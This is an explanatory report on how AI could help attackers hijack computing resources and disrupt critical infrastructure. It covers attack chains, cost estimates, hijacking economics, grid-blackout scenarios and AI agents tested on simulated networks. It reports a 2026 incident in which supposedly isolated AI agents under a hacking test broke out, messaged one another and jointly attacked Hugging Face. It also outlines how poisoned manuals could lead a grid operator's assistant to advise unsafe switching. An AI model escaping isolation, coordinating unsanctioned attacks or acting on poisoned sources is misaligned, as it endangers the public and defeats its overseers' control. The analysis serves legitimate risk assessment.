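# AI uplift for resource hijacking and the disruption of critical systems: the threat model and its evidence

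## The two harms, the stages of an attack and the meaning of uplift

In computer security, AI uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's success, speed, number of attacks or reach, compared with the same attacker using other tools. People worry about uplift for many kinds of crime, including two in which the attacker wants something other than the victim's data. Resource hijacking is using someone else's computing power, bandwidth or paid online services without permission. Operational disruption is stopping or degrading what an organisation does, such as supplying water or treating patients. Disruption matters most when it hits critical systems, the computers and control equipment that essential services depend on.

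Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to assist their operations, according to AI companies' security analyses cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whether AI also helps with the part of an attack that does the damage is a separate question, which researchers study through threat models. A threat model states who attacks what, by which steps, with what harm, and where AI would help.

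### Resource hijacking and operational disruption

Much of the vocabulary comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's goal. The last goal listed is Impact, which MITRE defines as trying to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy your systems and data".

Resource hijacking is one of the techniques under Impact. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019) covers computing power, network bandwidth, text-message services and cloud software. For example, an intruder might get into a company's cloud account and mine cryptocurrency at the company's expense. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) describes a more recent variant, "LLMjacking", in which the intruder hijacks cloud-hosted AI models. According to MITRE, preventive controls do little against any of this because the attacker is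 abusing ordinary features of the system.

Operational disruption spans several entries in the catalogue. On office computers, it includes ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, as well as deleting data and stopping services. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue for industrial equipment, with an Impact list that includes loss of availability (the operator cannot deliver the product or service), loss of control (operators cannot issue commands even after the interference has ended) and manipulation of control (the attacker changes the physical process). According to MITRE's *Loss of Productivity and Revenue* (2020), the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro switched most of its 160 manufacturing locations to manual working while it tried to recover from ransomware.

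A hijacker earns more the longer the victim's machines keep running and nobody checks the bill, whereas an extortionist or saboteur needs the victim to notice the attack. The two harms can overlap, because mining software can use so much of a machine's capacity that the machine stops responding, as MITRE warns.

### Office IT, operational technology and the control loop

A company that runs industrial equipment usually has two kinds of network. Office IT carries email, invoices and customer records, while operational technology (OT) monitors and controls the equipment. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes the main parts of OT: sensors that take measurements, actuators such as motors and pumps that make physical changes, and, between them, industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs).

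The PLC works in a loop of sensing, computing and acting. In a gas pipeline, a sensor reports the pressure. The PLC compares the reading with the instructions engineers have programmed into it, and if the pressure is too low, it commands the pumps to increase the flow. The loop then starts again with a new reading, which shows the effect. Human operators follow the process on screens, where they can also change the PLC's instructions. To harm the process, an attacker has to interfere with some part of this loop or prevent the operators from seeing what is happening.

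After getting into a plant's network, an attacker still needs process knowledge, which is an understanding of how that particular plant works and which changes would harm it. Past attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target's network acquiring it. Two factories that make the same product for the same company may have very different control systems, because floor layouts, regulations and equipment suppliers differ. Cary and Cebul regard this as a natural barrier to repeating an attack at many sites. The barrier is not complete, because ten companies held 67 percent of the world market for factory automation in 2019 and experience with one maker's devices partly carries over. Some safeguards, such as a mechanical pressure valve, have no network connection, so a hacker cannot reach them.

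### Indirect and direct disruption

Attackers can stop a physical service without touching any of this equipment. MITRE distinguishes losses that follow directly from an attack on industrial systems from losses that arise "tangentially", through an attack on office IT. On the indirect route the attacker disables office systems until operations stop. On the direct route the attacker manipulates the equipment that controls the physical process. (Cary and Cebul also write of direct and indirect manipulation, but they mean two ways of interfering with the control loop, and both belong to the direct route.)

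The standard case of indirect disruption is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a company whose 5,500 miles of pipe carry nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *DarkSide Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. Intruders entered the office network on 29 April 2021 through a remote-access account that the company had failed to close. Shortly before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note from DarkSide, a criminal group. A supervisor ordered a shutdown, and the whole pipeline had stopped by 6:10.

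Colonial's own staff, not the attackers, shut down the pipeline. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the company's chief executive told a committee of Congress that they did so to keep the malicious software from reaching the OT network, when they did not yet know where the attack had started or how far it had gone. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million and began returning its lines to service on 12 May. Idaho National Laboratory counts five days of shutdown. Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023) counts six, and adds that the gas shortages led to an emergency declaration covering 17 states and Washington, D.C. The shutdown halted the movement of about 2.5 million barrels of fuel a day. Nothing in the public account suggests that DarkSide knew anything about pumps or pressures.

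In a smaller incident at another pipeline operator, ransomware hit the OT network as well as the office network. CISA's *Ransomware Impacting Pipeline Operations*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that operators lost part of their view of the plant. The ransomware did not affect any PLC, and the company never lost control. Here too the company chose to shut down, for about two days.

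On 23 December 2015 attackers struck three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine within half an hour and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, states that the attackers caused the outage directly, by operating the companies' own control software much as an employee would. They had also planted malicious software, but none of it could cut the power itself. They damaged equipment to delay the repair and flooded one call centre with thousands of calls. The outage was modest by the standards of power cuts, and E-ISAC and SANS rate its effect on the Ukrainian system as a whole as low.

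The attack of 17 December 2016 centred on a single transmission substation and cut power to part of Kyiv. The outage lasted several hours at most; Cary and Cebul write of "several hours" in one place and "a short blackout" in another. Two security firms analysed a piece of malicious software, known as CrashOverride or Industroyer, that could send the switching commands itself and search an industrial network for equipment to attack. If the attackers used it, they did not have to operate the controls by hand and needed less prior knowledge of the network. E-ISAC and SANS's *Modular ICS Malware* (2017) judged the software capable of causing the outage but rated its use in the attack only "possibly true", because the victim had not confirmed it. Cary and Cebul, writing three years later, treat its use as fact.

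These attackers worked without AI, so their cases serve as a baseline. The direct attacks took a lot of effort and cut power for only a few hours, whereas ordinary ransomware led to a five-day stoppage.

### The attack chain

An attack chain is the sequence of stages from choosing a target to causing the harm. MITRE lists fifteen stages for office networks. Before touching the target, the attacker gathers information about it and acquires resources such as accounts, servers or malicious software. The attacker then gains initial access, often through a deceptive email or a stolen password, and runs code on a machine inside the network.

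Once the attacker has a foothold, the later stages begin. The attacker makes the foothold last, obtains higher permissions, hides among normal activity and weakens the defenders' security tools. The attacker also steals account names and passwords to get into more machines. The attacker then explores the network, moves through it, collects what is useful, keeps a channel open to the captured machines and may carry data out. The impact stage comes last. Real attacks skip or combine stages. At Colonial, for example, the attackers used the same forgotten account to get in and to stay in.

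The chain is longer for industrial targets. In 2015, Michael Assante and Robert Lee of SANS proposed a version with two stages. Stage 1 is the intrusion, which ends when the attacker has broken into the control system. In Stage 2, the attacker uses what they gained from the intrusion to prepare and carry out an attack on the physical process. E-ISAC and SANS stress that an intruder who has completed only Stage 1 has committed a breach but has not yet attacked the industrial process. In the Ukrainian case of 2015, the intruders may have had six months or more inside the systems for reconnaissance before a coordinated strike that took minutes.

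Resource hijacking can involve far fewer stages. A hijacker may need little more than a working login to a cloud account. This is one reason the bottleneck, the stage that most limits success, differs between the two harms.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker can do, so any claim about it needs a baseline. That baseline should be the same attacker without AI but with every other resource, including search engines, manuals, free hacking tools and the criminal market. Attackers can already buy a good deal of skill in that market. Idaho National Laboratory notes, for example, that DarkSide supplied its ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds. An AI system that can write ransomware therefore adds little for an attacker who could have rented ransomware instead. AI may add more at a stage where the attacker can't buy comparable help,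 as is likely when the attack requires knowledge of a particular water plant.

A simple product separates the forms that uplift can take:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

AI can raise each factor. An attacker may succeed in a larger share of attempts, and may make more of them because each takes less time. Attackers may also reach better-defended targets, which usually have more to lose, and this raises the harm per success. People who could not have mounted such an attack before may become able to. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the expected harm, and modest gains in several combine into a large one. The factors need different kinds of evidence. A laboratory test can help estimate the chance of success, but it provides very little evidence about how many new attackers will turn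 up.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage once the attacker has reached it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of gaining a foothold, a 50 percent chance of then reaching the control system and a 2 percent chance of then causing the intended effect. The overall chance is 0.5 percent. An AI that made the first two stages certain would raise it fourfold, to 2 percent. If the AI instead raised only the last stage's chance, from 2 to 20 percent, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to 5 percent. Evidence that an AI is good at breaking in therefore supports only limited conclusions about the damage it could help cause.

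In 2020, Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help advanced attackers model a plant and rehearse attacks on the model, and so fail less often, but not to help less sophisticated attackers. Success per attempt would therefore rise, but the number of attackers would not. Their prediction concerned specialised models that an attacker would have to train on data from the target's own plant. Their argument does not rule out that a general-purpose system that explains control engineering to anyone who asks would help beginners.

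AI can also help an attacker in two ways. It can assist a person, who asks it questions, judges the answers and carries out the attack. Or it can act as an agent, which is a model with access to software tools that plans the steps, runs them, reads the results and decides what to do next. Assistance mostly makes up for gaps in the attacker's knowledge. An agent can also make up for a shortage of labour, because one person can start many agents at once. To measure assistance, researchers compare people who have AI with people who do not. Tests of agents usually record how far a model gets alone, which measures its capability. Measuring uplift also requires comparing that result with what the attacker could have done without the agent. A failed run does not rule out uplift, because a person might have corrected the one mistake that stopped the agent.

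None of this shows the net effect on security, because defenders have AI too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviewed dozens of arguments about whether AI favours attackers or defenders and found no single answer.

### Tiers of attackers

How much AI adds depends on who is using it. Lohn sorts attackers by type: nation-states, cybercriminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political cause), thrill seekers and insiders. Risk models often rank them by capacity instead, on a five-step scale that RAND, a US research institute, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft. OC stands for operational capacity:

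- OC1: amateur attempts
- OC2: opportunistic efforts by professionals
- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- OC4: standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, typically state agencies
- OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions

A modeller can use such a scale to estimate the factors of the product for each tier, first without AI and then with it. DarkSide would fall at about OC3. E-ISAC and SANS judged the 2015 attacker to be "highly structured and resourced", which suggests OC4 or higher. Both placings are rough, and the scale leaves out motive, which matters particularly for disruption. Lohn describes terrorists as driven by disruption or destruction but historically low in technical ability, so a rise of one or two tiers would matter more for terrorists than for thrill seekers.

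## Scenarios in which AI lowers the barrier

A scenario is a threat model worked out for one kind of attacker and one kind of target. AI developers use scenarios to decide which abilities to test their models for and when to add safeguards.

### How developers build a scenario

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the Forum's members, a group of leading AI companies, understand the procedure. A company usually starts with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, which it identifies by studying past attacks, surveying experts and holding workshops. For each outcome, it describes the attacker, their skills and resources, the weaknesses they exploit, the stages of the attack and the amount of damage. It then looks for bottlenecks where help from an AI model would be necessary or a considerable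 advantage, and builds tests around them.

In one scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a syndicate of about ten people, at roughly level OC3 and with around $1 million in resources, attacks a company with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion, hoping for a ransom of about $1 million.

Most companies apply safeguards when a model can either give significant help to people with little security expertise or carry out a whole attack without a human. The Forum concedes that nobody has settled what "significant" means. It also leaves open how to treat uplift that adds up across many novices, as opposed to uplift that lets one actor mount a large attack. The harm from hijacking mostly accumulates over many attacks, while a national blackout would be a single large attack, so a threshold designed for one may miss the other.

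In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take a quantitative approach to finding bottlenecks. They argue that the main danger is AI drastically reducing the time or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of either. They propose tracking these requirements across a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of groceries.

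To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The sources included records of how known hacking groups had used Google's Gemini models. The attempts did not necessarily lead to successful attacks. For the last stage of the chain, the team's examples are finding sensitive documents in large data stores, automating routine steps such as logging into a compromised account, and automating the removal of data from email accounts. These tasks help an attacker steal data, but none of them disrupts a service or uses a hijacked computer's resources.

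The final basket has seven types of attack: phishing, malicious software (including ransomware), floods of traffic that make a system unavailable, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks through zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). It doesn't include resource hijacking, and sabotage of industrial equipment isn't a separate type, although Stuxnet, the software that attackers used against Iran's nuclear programme, appears as an example of a zero-day attack. The team chose types partly because AI seemed likely to help with them, so the basket isn't independent evidence that AI helps with attacks in general.

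### What the stages cost

The DeepMind team then asked ten of Google's offensive security specialists to estimate what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, two of them on critical infrastructure (Stuxnet and the 2015 Ukrainian power cut). For each phase of an attack, the specialists estimated any direct expenses and the working days a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. The team converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

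| Phase | What the attacker does | Cases in which it is a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Builds or adapts the attack tool | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets the tool to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to run it | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
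| Installation | Makes the foothold last | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the captured machines | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

The $525,000 in the last row comes almost entirely from SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020. Without it, the final phase costs $16,500 on average and makes up 11 percent of the total cost.

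Preparation accounts for most of the average cost of an attack, while the phases from installation onwards make up only about 27 percent. Each stage's share of the cost limits how much AI can save there. Reconnaissance and weaponization together account for 55 percent, so an AI that did both for free would still leave 45 percent of the average cost, making the attack slightly less than half as expensive. To reduce the cost to a tenth, AI would have to make the later stages cheaper as well.

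Cost is only part of what stops attackers, however. The specialists received a detailed description of what the original attacker had done in each phase, so their estimates leave out much of the work of finding out what to do, which may be most of the difficulty in sabotage. All the estimates also assume the same fairly skilled person, so they don't show how many people could complete a phase at all, and a beginner may be unable to complete one that is cheap for a Google expert.

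The team also ran a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, on 50 hacking exercises chosen to cover the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the twelve hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent on avoiding detection and attribution, 30 percent on developing malicious software, 11 percent on reconnaissance and about 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had only 30 commands per exercise and often failed because of simple syntax errors. In early 2025 the team concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale, and that this model could not give attackers a breakthrough. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date.

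Records of real attacks do not fill the gaps very well. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) rated AI's effect on each stage of an attack, from "no demonstrated effect" to large-scale use in the real world. They gave the highest rating to the last stage, whose harms include resource hijacking, but found that AI had been used only in research to stay inside a network after a restart or a change of password. They attribute much of this difference to the reports, most of which disclose the final damage but not how the attackers achieved it. The last stage's high rating may therefore mean only that AI was used at some stage of an attack that ended in harm.

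Scenarios can show which stages of an attack AI would make easier if attackers had it, and they can rule out concerns about stages that were never hard. They do not establish that anyone will attempt the attack, and a scenario's probability has to be estimated separately. They also include only the bottlenecks that someone has thought of.

### The economics of hijacking

A hijacker who mines cryptocurrency or resells access to AI models needs each victim to bring in more than it costs to find, enter and hold. Let *A* be the cost of one attempt, *p* the chance that it succeeds, *R* the income from a victim for as long as access lasts, and *K* the cost of keeping that access. Then:

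expected profit per attempt = *p* × (*R* − *K*) − *A*

A victim is worth attacking when *R* is greater than *K* + *A*/*p*. Cheaper labour lowers both *A* and *K*, so victims that used to be too small become profitable.

The following numbers are illustrative. They assume labour at $50 an hour and an AI that saves time without improving the chance of success.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
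| Labour per attempt | 3 hours ($150) | 30 minutes ($25) |
| Tools and fees per attempt | $10 | $15 |
| Labour to keep access for 40 days | 1 hour ($50) | 12 minutes ($10) |
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% |
| Smallest income that makes a victim worth attacking | $370 | $90 |
| Attempts in a 35-hour week | 10 | 58 |

If a victim's computers would earn the hijacker $5 a day, or $200 over 40 days, the hijacker loses $85 on an average attempt without AI and makes $55 with it. AI also lets the hijacker make nearly six times as many attempts. If AI helped the hijacker stay hidden for 80 days instead of 40, income and upkeep would both double, but the hijacker would still pay for entry only once, so the profit per attempt would rise to $150.

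Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a general version of this argument. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, says small organisations have benefited from "attacker scarcity". On this view, a software company with 50 employees has been fairly safe from expert intruders because there are few of them and they have better targets. If AI reduces the effort needed per target, small organisations become worth attacking. AI could do this by speeding up the steps that used to require a specialist, without running the whole attack. Irregular's evidence comes from its own tests, and its industry would benefit if others believed the claim, so the argument needs support from records of actual victims.

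The savings depend on how much labour hijackers use to begin with, so they may be smaller than in the example. Someone who already scans the internet with a script and exploits the same weakness everywhere does almost no extra work for each additional victim, so AI would save them little. AI would help more with targets that vary too much for a script, such as cloud accounts with unusual permissions, because a model can read an unfamiliar configuration and adapt. Hijackers who steal accounts on AI services can also use the models those accounts provide for their next intrusion.

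Defenders can make hijacking less profitable by detecting it sooner. If a provider notices odd usage after two days instead of 40, the hijacker's income in the example falls from $200 to $10, which is less than even the AI-assisted hijacker needs. Automated monitoring of bills and usage is among the easier defenses to build, and it works against every hijacker.

This scenario does not require AI to be good at the impact stage, where the hijacker mostly uses the victim's systems for what they ordinarily do. Uplift should show up as more victims, smaller victims and longer intrusions. More sophisticated mining software would be weak evidence of uplift.

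### Stopping a service through the office network

The indirect route to disruption mostly requires ordinary ransomware skills: getting into a network, moving through it, taking over accounts and encrypting files. AI models learn these skills from the same public material as network administrators, and the skills carry over from one victim to the next.

The economics of extortion are similar to those of resource hijacking, except that the attacker collects a ransom instead of a daily income. If each attempt cost less, a small water supplier or a district hospital would be worth attacking even if it could pay only a modest sum. The attackers need not have any interest in the water supply itself.

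The size of the harm depends less on the attacker than on how the victim responds. Colonial's managers shut down their pipeline, whereas Norsk Hydro moved most of its sites to manual working. Using AI to encrypt an office network faster does not determine which of these happens. On this route, AI would therefore probably cause more frequent stoppages, most of them about as long as those that ransomware already causes. *The Big One* (2026), in which Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what they feared, makes the stronger claim that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises simply by scaling up and speeding up existing tools. That could happen if many organisations stopped at once and had to compete for the same repair specialists. More attacks alone would not be enough, because victims can borrow help from one another when stoppages are spread over a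 year.

### Stopping a service through its control equipment

The direct route begins in much the same way but then requires process knowledge. Whether AI can supply it depends on which part the attacker lacks.

Some of the knowledge needed to disrupt a plant is general, such as how a pump station or substation works and what operators fear, and some concerns a manufacturer's products. Both kinds are in textbooks and manuals, and a model that has learned from them can explain them to a beginner. The rest is specific to the plant, such as which controller drives which valve, what the safety equipment will override, and how staff react to an alarm. General training doesn't provide this knowledge, because it is in the plant's own drawings and logs and in its employees' heads.

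An attacker has to steal that last part or observe it from inside the network. AI could still shorten the work. Google had already recorded AI being used to sort sensitive documents out of a large store, and a model that can read engineering drawings might reduce months of study to days. The attacker would then lack data rather than expertise, and would still need access to documents that are complete and up to date. Documents at old plants are often out of date.

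Attacks on physical processes are also hard to practice. An agent that attacks a web server can fail a hundred times, read the error messages and try again. A wrong command to a physical process may set off an alarm, or do nothing visible because a mechanical safeguard absorbed it, and the attacker may not learn which. A simulation of the plant would help, but building an accurate one takes the knowledge that the attacker lacks. These difficulties would matter less at a poorly protected site where any crude interference causes a stoppage. Reported attacks on small utilities are evidence about how common such sites are.

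*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and critical infrastructure from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, names three main consequences of attackers' new AI capabilities: lower costs, a larger pool of attackers and less time for defenders to respond. The threats it lists under this heading are reconnaissance, deceiving staff, adapting malware, developing exploits and coordinating multi-stage attacks. These all help an attacker reach a plant's control equipment, but none amounts to knowing how that particular plant will behave.

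The same survey describes a way around the barrier. Suppose a grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults engineering manuals, fault records and notes on the network's layout. An attacker who corrupts one of these sources could lead the assistant to recommend an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a hurried operator might carry it out. Thapa and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as a report of an event. If it is realistic, the victim's own assistant would supply part of the process knowledge, and a trusted employee would issue the command. The attacker would still have to know enough to make the bad advice dangerous.

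### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

The most severe version of the direct route is a long blackout across much of a country. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, examines one such case in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* It estimates that an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic losses, or about $1,000 per person.

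GovAI estimates that this would cause ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar figure. One hundred million people without power for 168 hours would lose 16.8 billion person-hours. If the 225,000 Ukrainian customers were without power for six hours each, they lost 1.35 million customer-hours. The ratio is about 12,000, or somewhat lower if each customer represents several people.

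GovAI analysed two ways of causing a long outage. The attacker could physically damage critical equipment, which takes far longer to replace than software takes to reinstall. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, says that replacing transformers can take years. Alternatively, the attacker could trigger and sustain a cascading blackout, in which the failure of one part of the grid overloads others until they disconnect too. Engineers begin restoring power as soon as it fails, so an attacker who wants a week-long blackout has to keep defeating them for a week. The attackers in Ukraine damaged equipment to delay repairs, but the outages still lasted only hours.

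In GovAI's analysis, the operational capacity to coordinate diverse capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets is what limits the attacker. Neither pathway has a single narrow technical bottleneck, which complicates the usual method of building tests around bottlenecks. A developer could measure a sharp improvement in a model's skill at finding software flaws or programming controllers and still learn little about whether the $100 billion attack had become more feasible.

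Some features of the grid support GovAI's emphasis on coordination. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in a 2017 memo that the US grid has about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations, and that attacking it would take months of planning and a team with broad expertise. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) expects solar panels, batteries and other small sources to increase the number of targets an adversary must disrupt, but it also notes that new companies now pool and control the power from many of these sources. If one such company controls thousands of batteries, an attacker might reach them all through its systems, with less work than the number of targets suggests.

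### Cheap parallel agents

A group that wanted to attack a hundred sites used to need teams of people, managers for the teams and a way to keep everyone quiet. AI agents can be copied, and the copies don't need to be recruited or paid. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that AI-driven programs could coordinate attacks on many targets at once. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, warns that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish would threaten harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons and might be easier to acquire.

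An incident in July 2026 makes coordination among agents less speculative. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. No person had organised them. But they all worked on one target, which was reachable over the internet, and they did not have to produce a physical effect or strike at a set time. The attacker in GovAI's scenario, by contrast, must do separate work at dozens to hundreds of places and make the effects happen at the same time.

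Having many agents helps with part of this problem. In an example that again uses invented figures, the blackout requires success at 60 sites. An attacker who prepares exactly 60, with a 95 percent chance at each, succeeds at all 60 about 5 percent of the time. An attacker with plenty of agents could try 600 sites and expect 60 successes even if the chance at each were only 10 percent, provided that any 60 would do. A scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, gives that assumption some support, because 93 million people lose power in it although only 10 percent of the targeted generators go down. Unreliable agents would be good enough for an attack of that kind.

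An attacker who makes up for poor agents by using more of them is also more likely to give the plan away. Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance of discovering each attempt in time to warn the whole industry. An attacker making 60 attempts would then avoid discovery 55 percent of the time, and one making 600 only 0.2 percent of the time. This assumes that one discovery is enough to protect everybody. That was not so in 2017, when the Council on Foreign Relations described this sort of information sharing as being in its infancy. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a defender who learns to recognise one agent may recognise them all. The attacker may benefit too, because a trick that works at one site may work at every site with the same equipment.

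Parallel agents therefore weaken the part of GovAI's argument that rests on labour. An attacker no longer has to find hundreds of skilled people, which was an obstacle for everyone except the largest states. Agents help less with the plant-specific knowledge that each target requires, and they may make it harder to keep many footholds hidden until the day of the attack. The objection to GovAI's argument would be much stronger with evidence that agents can keep undetected access to many different industrial networks at once, which a high score on a single network, however complex, would not show.

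### Retaliation and the choice of threshold

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. To argue this, GovAI divides potential attackers into two groups.

Attacking the grid is so hard for less skilled attackers that an AI capable of helping them succeed would probably be more dangerous in other areas. Developers would then have reason to restrict it before they had to consider the risk to the grid, provided those other dangers have effective thresholds of their own.

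The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. GovAI argues that the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside an active conflict, so making the attack easier for them has an unclear effect on the risk. This is consistent with *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), which cites a senior US energy official's view that the country has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but that hackers probably hold access they could use later. Such deterrence discourages states from using access but does little to stop them from acquiring it. If a war began, that access would already be in place, and AI might have helped them gain more of it.

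Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that stealthier attacks would weaken the threat of retaliation and might lead a victim to strike back at an innocent party. *Superintelligence Strategy* also says AI-assisted attacks would be harder to trace. This worry seems overstated for the $100 billion case, though anonymity is more plausible for smaller attacks. A state that attacked a hundred sites in peacetime would be gambling that nobody could identify it, even though investigators would have a hundred sites to examine and a week-long national blackout to motivate them.

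Terrorists are a harder case for GovAI's argument. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that non-state groups may be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure because they fear retaliation less and answer to fewer people. GovAI would have to reply that these groups, though undeterred, lack the means to attack. That reply holds as long as coordination remains difficult, so the effect of parallel agents on coordination matters more for terrorists than for states.

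GovAI prefers to focus on attacks that cause $10 billion of damage, which appear "qualitatively easier" than $100 billion attacks and may give developers more useful thresholds. A $10 billion attack would still be unprecedented. If damage were proportional to the number of people affected and the length of the outage, it would leave about 10 million people without power for a week, over a thousand times the disruption in Ukraine. But the attacker might need to reach far fewer sites than in a $100 billion attack, and a group with moderate skills might need AI's help to do so. A developer that waited for evidence that AI could enable a $100 billion attack could miss the point at which the smaller attack became possible.

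Deterrence also pushes attackers towards smaller attacks. In the largest grid scenario of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, an attacker at level OC4 wants to be able to cut off about one million customers during a future crisis. The attacker aims to cause billions of dollars in losses and shake public confidence without doing enough damage to make retaliation certain. If each customer is counted as one person, the attack would affect about a hundredth as many people as the one in GovAI's scenario.

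Even $10 billion is far above the damage from ordinary attacks on utilities. Several specialists think that talk of catastrophe distracts from what criminals and states already do with AI. One of them is Robert Lee, who helped devise the two-stage attack chain for industrial targets and now heads the security company Dragos. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, relaying a Financial Times article, reports his view that things are not as bad as people like to imagine, but worse than most of them realise.

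## Tests on simulated office networks

Attackers who take the indirect route to disruption go through office IT, and researchers can test that part of an attack without endangering anyone. They instruct an AI agent to take over a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests advanced models before release, has published several such tests. In April 2026 a model took over AISI's weakly defended range for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December two models had taken over a hardened range in every run they completed.

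### How a range test works

The designers first choose where the agent starts. AISI's early ranges placed it inside the network, so they did not test whether it could break in, which can be a hard part of a real attack. The agent receives a goal and a computer to work from, and then works without help. A simple program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the output.

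The designers also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) the model can process in one run. An agent that runs out of tokens fails, even if it was still making progress.

Designers can score a run by dividing the intended route into steps and counting how many the agent completes. This partial credit lets them compare two models that both fail. But the designers must know the route in advance, so they usually plant the weaknesses themselves. Steps also differ in difficulty, so an agent that completes half of them may have done much less than half of the work.

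Finally, the designers decide whether anyone defends the network. In a well-run company, staff watch for alarms, lock stolen accounts and disconnect infected machines. AISI's early ranges had no such staff and no defensive software, and an agent's score did not drop if it did something that would have set off an alarm.

### Why isolated puzzles measure less

Most earlier tests used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level puzzles test single skills, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and may take people days or weeks.

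Having to link many steps together can make an attack much harder to complete, as a rough calculation shows. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level puzzles. If an attack had 32 steps, each with a 73 percent chance of success, and one failure ended it, the model would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. It would need a 96 percent chance at every step to finish three times in ten. Real agents do far better than one in 24,000 because they can retry and because many steps are probably easier than an expert puzzle. But a puzzle score does not measure how well a model recovers from a mistake or uses a password it found hours earlier.

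Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that in an April 2025 contest, teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, but the humans did far better on the final challenges, which required several steps. Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking exercises and training, published these figures while launching a product for testing AI agents, and the models tested are now old.

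AISI also converts its puzzle results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen reliability, here 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

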